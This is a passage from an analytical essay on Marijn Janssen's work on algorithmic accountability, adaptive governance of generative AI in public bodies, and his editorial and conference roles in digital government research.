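Besides the American courts, they discussed two European cases. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined personal data from many agencies to look for fraud and marked whole neighbourhoods as suspect. In Britain, an algorithm sorted visa applications by how much scrutiny they needed, which led to fears of "speedy boarding for white people".

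They gave seven reasons why explanations fall short. Most people lack the knowledge to assess an explanation, and the experts who simplify it for them have to make choices that others can dispute. The systems often combine several algorithms. They also learn from new data and affect each person differently, so an explanation may be out of date by the following month or true for one applicant but not another. It may also give a plausible cause that the algorithm did not actually use. Many of the problems are also "wicked", meaning that people disagree about the facts and about what a good solution would be.

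De Bruijn and colleagues expected the reaction to depend on how politicised an issue is and how much the decision affects people. For a routine decision with little impact, people may not want an explanation, and simple rules may work better than AI. When the stakes are high and the issue is politically charged, opponents will always find grounds to distrust the explanation. A refusal is more likely than an approval to cause a dispute, since the person refused has a reason to make it political.

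This seems plausible, but the three cases cannot be used to test it. The researchers selected them as examples of failure and placed all three in the high-impact, highly politicised group partly because of the reaction that followed. A proper test would classify decisions before measuring how people respond to them.

It is also unclear what counts as failure in the case of SyRI. People objected to a system that could treat anyone as a suspect, and a clearer explanation would probably have strengthened their objection. That would have reduced trust in the system but improved accountability, because the public would have understood what the government was doing and rejected it. The same problem came up with open data, where transparency can reduce trust by revealing poor decisions.

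De Bruijn and colleagues proposed seven strategies:

1. Explain the decision instead of the AI. A judge has to give reasons for a verdict, and a risk score is not enough.
2. Negotiate the main choices in an algorithm with the people it affects.
3. Explain how the algorithm came about, including who took part and how they handled disagreements.
4. Set up institutions, such as regulators and review committees, that can stand up to developers and users.
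5. Use competing algorithms trained on separate data, and let a human decide when they disagree.
6. Design algorithms around chosen values, and check whether variables such as race affect the results.
7. Ask professionals to judge some of the same cases, and study the differences.

The first strategy would help Anna most. If the caseworker had to write that her household earned too much because her son lived with her, Anna could reply that he did not live there. A technical account of the algorithm might not have mentioned him. Competing algorithms would not help if they used the same outdated register, which is presumably why the researchers wanted independent data. Checking for racial bias may require a public body to hold data on race, which conflicts with the 2020 advice to collect as little sensitive data as possible. De Bruijn and colleagues admitted that the strategies could be slow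 and expensive and might not work.

### From the pandemic to generative AI

Adaptive governance means that organisations revise their rules and structures as circumstances change. Janssen and Haiko van der Voort wrote about it in 2016 and again in 2020, when governments had to respond to COVID-19 with little reliable information. They distinguished agility, a quick response within existing structures, from adaptability, which may require changing those structures. They thought governments needed both speed and careful analysis, and both central and local decisions. This resembles the conflict between stability and innovation that Janssen saw in Dutch government IT.

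Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, raises this problem again. *Responsible governance of generative AI* (Janssen, 2025) mentions a 2023 survey in which 75% of companies were considering banning it. A year later, another survey found that 97% of organisations allowed their staff to use it. An organisation that wrote its rules in 2023 with a ban in mind would soon have needed new ones.

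Janssen describes generative AI as part of a complex adaptive system, in which many agents, including officials, software suppliers, citizens and the AI models, react to one another and nobody directs the whole. He compares organisations to a flock of birds, whose movement emerges from the simple rules each bird follows. If a supplier updates a model, for example, staff may start using it for new tasks, citizens may write their applications differently, and managers may then change the procedure. Researchers who studied only the model would learn little about these changes.

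He concludes that a public body should guide such a system rather than try to control it, and should start from what society values, not only from what the law permits. He gives the example of a Dutch agency that followed the letter of the law when it refused benefits to certain groups, some of whom fell into poverty or took out predatory loans. The public body should also assess the effects on society before it releases an application, and settle who is accountable for the system as a whole. It must make sure that staff can judge what the AI produces, and he compares giving the technology to people who cannot do this to handing car keys to somebody who cannot drive.

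The 2020 experiment is now dated in one respect, because its algorithms gave only a suggestion and, at most, the rules behind it. A generative model can also write a convincing justification, even when its suggestion is wrong.

In his dissertation, which also dealt with independent agents, Janssen built a model, ran it and compared the results. The 2025 article offers a way of looking at organisations but makes no comparable predictions. Its explanation that AI is unpredictable because it learns by itself is also doubtful, since most generative models do not retrain themselves while people use them. Their suppliers release new versions, and a public body may be able to test a version before switching to it. This leaves more room for ordinary control than Janssen suggests, although it does not make the behaviour of staff and citizens any easier to predict.

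Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, independently argued that governance and AI should evolve together. Others have started from similar ideas about complexity but recommended different policies. Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison (2025), in *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI*, prefer soft law and private governance. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025) calls for early intervention and for risk thresholds that trigger a response from regulators.

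Thresholds would also make Janssen's view easier to test. For example, a city could decide in advance to suspend a system if more than a certain share of appeals succeeded. Researchers could then compare public bodies that keep revising their rules with similar ones that keep them fixed. If the bodies with fixed rules caught as many harmful decisions at a lower cost, that would be evidence against his view.

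Janssen says that people fail to take responsibility because nobody understands the full system, so he proposes that the parties be jointly accountable. This is an improvement for Anna only if somebody has to reply to her. The arrangement has failed if she still has to go back and forth between the city, the register and the supplier.

### How AI changes the organisation

In a 2025 study, Janssen, with Luca Tangi and Paula Rodriguez Müller of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Seville, examined what public bodies have to change when they introduce AI. They interviewed experts and analysed the answers using sociotechnical theory, which treats an organisation's people and technology as two systems that affect each other. They found that AI changes working routines, extends what employees can do and creates new relationships within the organisation. It also requires technical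 changes, such as better data collection and processing.

This supports the 2016 claim that algorithms depend on their surroundings, and adds that the surroundings change too. Tangi and colleagues mention the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which many citizens were falsely accused of fraud. They observe that studies of such cases often focus more on improving the algorithm than on how the organisation works. They also draw on earlier work by Janssen with Nouws and Dobbe, who used the term "algorithmic digital cages" for systems that come to control the civil servants who use them. A caseworker using such a system might know that Anna's son has moved out but be unable to record it.

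Expert interviews are a good way to find out what kinds of change AI involves, but they cannot show which changes lead to better decisions. There should be enough cases to study this, since the European Commission had counted 1,295 uses of AI in European public bodies by 2024, about 40% of them already in operation.

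## Editing Government Information Quarterly and leading the IFIP conferences

Research on digital government appears in a few specialist journals and conferences, and the people who run them help decide what the field studies. Janssen edited one of these journals, Government Information Quarterly (GIQ), with Tomasz Janowski for about ten years. He also chaired the working group behind one of the field's long-running conferences.

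### What editors and chairs decide

*Guarding Digital Government Publication Channels* (Janowski, Estevez and Janssen, 2024) describes how a journal like GIQ handles manuscripts. The editor-in-chief sees each one first and can reject it without review (a desk rejection) if it is off-topic, weak or adds too little. Otherwise the editor-in-chief passes it to a handling editor, who finds at least two independent reviewers and then accepts the paper, rejects it or sends it back for changes. GIQ rejects many papers in the first round of reviews and fewer in later rounds.

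Editors have a wider influence when they revise the journal's scope, appoint associate editors, approve special issues or ask particular researchers to write on a topic. A special issue on AI in welfare offices, for example, gives researchers a deadline and a likely readership, which may lead some of them to choose that subject over another. Conference programme chairs have similar powers over the conference's themes and its committee of reviewers. The chair of a working group is less directly involved with individual papers, and probably has the most influence through the conferences the group organises.

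Janowski and colleagues also argue that editors change the field by recruiting reviewers from outside it, who bring their own methods. This is plausible, but the three were describing their own job and did not measure the effect. Measuring it would be hard, because papers on AI would have become more common under any editor.

GIQ's decisions probably matter more to authors than its competitors' decisions. Its impact factor for 2022, roughly the average number of times its articles from the previous two years were cited that year, was 7.8. Two other specialist journals, *Transforming Government* and *Information Polity*, had impact factors of 2.6 and 2.0.

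### The journal and its editors

*Reflections on the nature of digital government research* (Janssen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) marked GIQ's 50th anniversary. They trace the journal to *Government Publications Review*, which began in 1973 and, by their account, was renamed GIQ in 1984. In a signed section of the article, Helen Liu of National Taiwan University treats 1984 as the founding date and names Hernon and McClure as the founding editors. The volume numbers fit her version better, since volume 42 came out in 2025.

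In its first decade the journal dealt mostly with how people find and use government documents. Its focus shifted to digital government around 2002, and it later added social media, open data, smart cities and AI. Some questions stayed the same. Liu points out that a 1988 article already covered concerns about privacy and surveillance, which researchers now study in smart cities.

John Bertot edited GIQ from 2005 to 2014. Janssen and Janowski succeeded him as editors-in-chief and introduced themselves in a 2015 editorial, *Tribute to John Bertot and message from the incoming Editors-in-Chief*. Janowski had founded ICEGOV, a conference series on electronic governance, and was the founding head of a United Nations University unit on the same subject. Janssen had co-edited the 2014 ICEGOV proceedings with Elsa Estevez, his co-author on lean government.

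In January 2019, while Janowski and Janssen were editors, GIQ printed a critique by Daniel Jung of an earlier GIQ article about whether people in Gambia accept e-government, according to dblp's *Government Information Quarterly, Volume 36* (2019). Jung's subtitle included the phrase "questions to its publishers". Janowski and Janssen added an editors' note on the refutation, and the issue opened with an article on how to review, by Janssen and Frank Bannister of Trinity College Dublin. The editors deserve credit for publishing an attack on their own journal, although the case also shows that peer review at GIQ can fail.

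In 2025, Queen Mary University of London's *Shaping the Future of Digital Government Research* announced the appointment of Panos Panagiotopoulos as co-editor-in-chief alongside Soon Ae Chun of the City University of New York. Janowski is now the journal's International Engagement Editor, according to the Digital Government Society's *Officers*. Janssen presumably stepped down as editor-in-chief at about the same time, though his biography on the ICEGOV website still gives him the title. Chun died while the anniversary article was in preparation, and the Digital Government Society's *27th Annual International Conference on Digital Government Research*, held in 2026, paid tribute to her. It is unclear who has taken her place.

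It is also unclear who handles papers by the journal's own editors, and Elsevier's description of *Government Information Quarterly* gives no rule on this. This matters because Janssen published in GIQ while he edited it. One such paper is the anniversary article, whose authors include Janssen, Janowski and Panagiotopoulos. They declare no competing financial interests or personal relationships, but the declaration does not mention their editorial posts, and the article does not identify who oversaw its reviews.

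### What Janssen asks of a paper

The anniversary article has eleven signed contributions, with an unsigned introduction and conclusion. Its contribution statement credits Janssen with drafting the text and supervising the project, and the other contributors with their own drafts. The introduction is therefore probably the best guide to what he wanted from authors.

Janssen wanted researchers to understand both the technology and the setting in which it is used. If a city moved its building permits online, for example, a researcher might compare waiting times before and after without looking at how the software works, or test the software thoroughly but take the permit office as given. Janssen would also want to know how the clerks got around an awkward form, how the developers then changed it, and what happened to applicants without a computer.

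He also asked authors to use several theories instead of one, and to produce results that officials can act on. This follows from his view that technology, people, policies and institutions all change together. But such studies are harder to test. If the software and the office keep changing each other, a researcher cannot easily tell which one shortened waiting times. A researcher with four theories can also explain almost any result afterwards.

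The signed contributions give some idea of how closely GIQ's articles fit this description. The contributors used different databases and periods, so their totals differ.

| Contributors | Articles examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Scholl | 1,005, from 1996 to early 2024 | 48 were policy analyses |
| Dwivedi and Hughes | The 25 most cited | 23 were on emerging topics |
| Janowski and Durkiewicz | 1,885, since 1984 | 73% of abstracts named no country |
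| Ojo | 2,321, from 1984 to 2024 | 236 named a theory in the abstract or keywords |

The low number of policy analyses is surprising for a journal that began with information policy. Hans Jochen Scholl of the University of Washington suggested that the editors might need to encourage more of them, perhaps with a special issue.

The abstracts seem to show little of the attention to context that Janssen asked for, but this measure is crude. Janowski and Jaromir Durkiewicz searched for the names of the 193 United Nations member states, so an abstract about "Dutch courts" or "the city of Chicago" would not count, even if the whole article were about that context. Their other figures are more reliable. Among articles for which they could establish the authors' affiliations, 23% had authors from more than one country.

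Yogesh Dwivedi and Laurie Hughes took their result as a sign that GIQ's most influential work deals with new subjects. That may be true, since later papers cite the first paper on a subject. But Dwivedi and Hughes looked only at successful articles. If the journal's neglected articles were on new subjects just as often, novelty would not explain why some articles were more influential than others.

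Their figures imply that the 25 articles had about 14 citations each in policy documents, while the most popular one had 1,862 academic citations. Officials may well use an idea without citing its source, so the policy count probably understates the journal's influence on governments. Interviews, case studies and reviews were cited more in policy documents than statistical studies, with one exception.

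Janssen and Zhang invited people who had written for GIQ, reviewed for it or sat on its board, and not everyone replied. The contributors were therefore not neutral judges, but some were still critical. Gabriela Viale Pereira found only a few papers that brought researchers and practitioners together in the way she thought the field needed. Panagiotopoulos wrote that the journal receives many competent literature reviews whose contribution is unclear.

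### Is the field thin on theory?

The introduction's request for several theories relates to an old complaint that e-government research lacks theory. Grönlund (2004), in *State of the Art in e-Gov Research*, examined 170 papers from three major e-government conferences and found that few produced or tested a theory. Grönlund's 2008 version describes many of them as stories about a single case, with no theory and no structured data. Grönlund concluded that the conferences had to set standards for both rigour and relevance if e-government was to become a distinct field.

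Heeks and Bailur made a similar criticism in a 2007 GIQ article, which became one of the journal's most cited of that decade. They thought researchers did not build on each other's theories, which left their knowledge fragmented.

Scholl replied to these critics in the anniversary article. He agreed that nobody had produced a general theory of digital government in 25 years, but did not regret it. Information systems researchers had searched for decades for a general theory of their own subject without success, and he praised GIQ for its "elegant abstinence" from such attempts. He also denied that digital government research lacked theory, and listed about a dozen theories that GIQ authors use. One is the technology acceptance model, which predicts whether people will use a system from how useful and how easy to use they think it is.

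Scholl is right that a field can do without a general theory. Medicine has no general theory of disease, but doctors can still test whether a drug works. His list is a weaker answer, because the critics had not said that authors never mention theories. Grönlund complained that authors seldom produce or test them, and an author can cite institutional theory in the introduction without ever testing it. Heeks and Bailur complained that the results do not accumulate.

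Adegboyega Ojo's count, in the same article, makes the reply look even weaker. He used two language models to search abstracts and keywords, checked a sample of about 50 by hand, and found a theory in only about 10% of the articles. He noted that others may use a theory in the main text without naming it in the abstract. The variety of theories is harder to discount, because Ojo found more than 150 theoretical frameworks in 236 articles. Some articles name several and a few frameworks are popular, so many of the others can have appeared only once or twice. Scholl would call this variety pluralism, but it is also what Heeks and Bailur meant by fragments.

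A better reply would point to work that builds on earlier research. In 2017 Dwivedi, Janssen and others published a model of why people adopt e-government services, which drew on nine earlier models of technology adoption. Jung's critique of the Gambian study is another example, since it disputed a published test of a theory. These cases show that researchers in the field can build on and correct its theories, but they don't show that this usually happens.

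The anniversary article does not settle whether digital government needs its own theories. Its conclusion credits GIQ with "robust, native theories" and calls for more. Euripidis Loukis, one of the contributors, instead describes a widely discussed lack of them, which he says researchers can make up for by combining theories from other fields. The answer depends largely on what counts as a theory. One of the best-known native examples is a 2001 model by Layne and Lee that divides the growth of e-government into four stages. The model is useful for comparing governments, but it does not explain why only some of them advance to the next stage.

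### Working Group 8.5 and the EGOV conference

The International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) set up Working Group 8.5 in 1987 to study information systems in public administration and improve their quality. The group organises conferences and publishes books. Janssen has held roles in the group and its annual EGOV conference since 2009.

| Period | Role |
|---|---|
| From 2009 | Conference chair of the EGOV series |
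| 2011 | Organiser of the EGOV conference in Delft |
| 2015–2017 | Vice-chair of the working group, under Scholl |
| 2020–2023 | Chair of the working group |
| 2024 | One of 17 conference chairs |

An older biography under the name of Nyenrode Business University, a Dutch business school where Janssen also taught, lists his conference roles up to 2011. The University of Washington's *IFIP EGOV-ePart 2016 Conference* (2016) and the Digital Government Society's *International Federation for Information Processing, Working Group 8.5* list the working group's officers. Neither covers 2018, 2019 or the years after 2023, so Janssen may have become chair before 2020 or stayed on after 2023.

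Several of the people he worked with there also edited books with him. He edited the 2014 proceedings with Scholl, Bannister and Maria Wimmer, and TU Delft lists him as an editor for 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2020. Ida Lindgren of Linköping University in Sweden was one of his two vice-chairs from 2020, and Efthimios Tambouris of the University of Macedonia in Greece was secretary. In 2021 Tambouris moderated a panel at which Janssen spoke for GIQ. According to *Publishing Research in Digital Government* (Tambouris, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the panel was to discuss whether certain beliefs were "fact or myth", including the belief that a field drawing on many disciplines does not need rigorous methods. Grönlund had accused digital government research of something close to this.

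EGOV, a conference on electronic government, grew by merging with ePart, which covered electronic participation by citizens, and CeDEM, which covered e-democracy and open government. EGOV and ePart met as one event in 2016, with five tracks, and by 2018 the conference carried all three names. The subjects overlap. For example, a city that publishes its budget as open data and then invites comments on it would interest all three groups. The merged conference keeps some specialisation through its tracks. It had twelve in 2024, including two on AI.

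Ubacht, Crompvoets, Csáki and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial to the EGOV-CeDEM-part 2024 CEUR proceedings*, explain how that year's conference, in Ghent and Leuven, chose its papers. At least three reviewers read each submission without knowing who had written it, and the conference accepted 42%. Track chairs and their close collaborators could not submit to their own track, but they could submit to another track or to a special one that a general chair handled. The general chairs also moved papers if they found a conflict of interest. Ubacht and colleagues do not say who handled the general chairs' own papers, but the rules they describe are still much clearer than anything in GIQ's public description.

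IFIP has another conference series, I3E, on e-business, e-services and e-society, which is closer to the subject of Janssen's dissertation. He organised its 2015 meeting in Delft and was programme chair the following year.

### The Digital Government Society and the rankings

The Digital Government Society runs dg.o, the other main conference series in the field. Janssen's profile on The Org lists him as a member of the society's board, but he is not among its officers and board members for 2026. Janowski is president-elect.

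The society, the journal and the conferences have many people in common. Yu-Che Chen, the society's president, is an associate editor of GIQ. Anastasija Nikiforova sits on the society's board and on GIQ's editorial board, and was a chair of the 2024 EGOV conference. Chun had been president of the society before she edited GIQ. This overlap makes it easier to coordinate events and find reviewers, but an author whose approach does not appeal to this group may meet the same people at the next journal or conference. Janssen and his co-authors recommended reviewers from outside the field for their methods, and such reviewers could also reduce that risk.

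The society made Janssen a fellow in 2022, according to AMiner. That year, a paper on the Dutch government's move to quantum-safe encryption won the best management paper award at dg.o, according to his TU Delft page.

His biographies also say that surveys published in 2009, 2014 and 2016 ranked him among the leading researchers in e-government. They do not explain how the surveys worked, which matters because a count of publications measures something different from a poll of colleagues. Apolitical included him in its lists of the 100 most influential people in digital government in 2018 and 2019, but the biographies do not explain how it chose people either. One says that Apolitical "nominated" him and another that it ranked him.

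Elsevier gave Janssen and his Delft colleague Jolien Ubacht the GIQ Top Author Award in December 2021 because a paper they wrote was among the journal's ten most cited that year, according to TU Delft's *GIQ Top Author Award*. The comparison covered every paper in GIQ's history, so older articles had had more time to become known.
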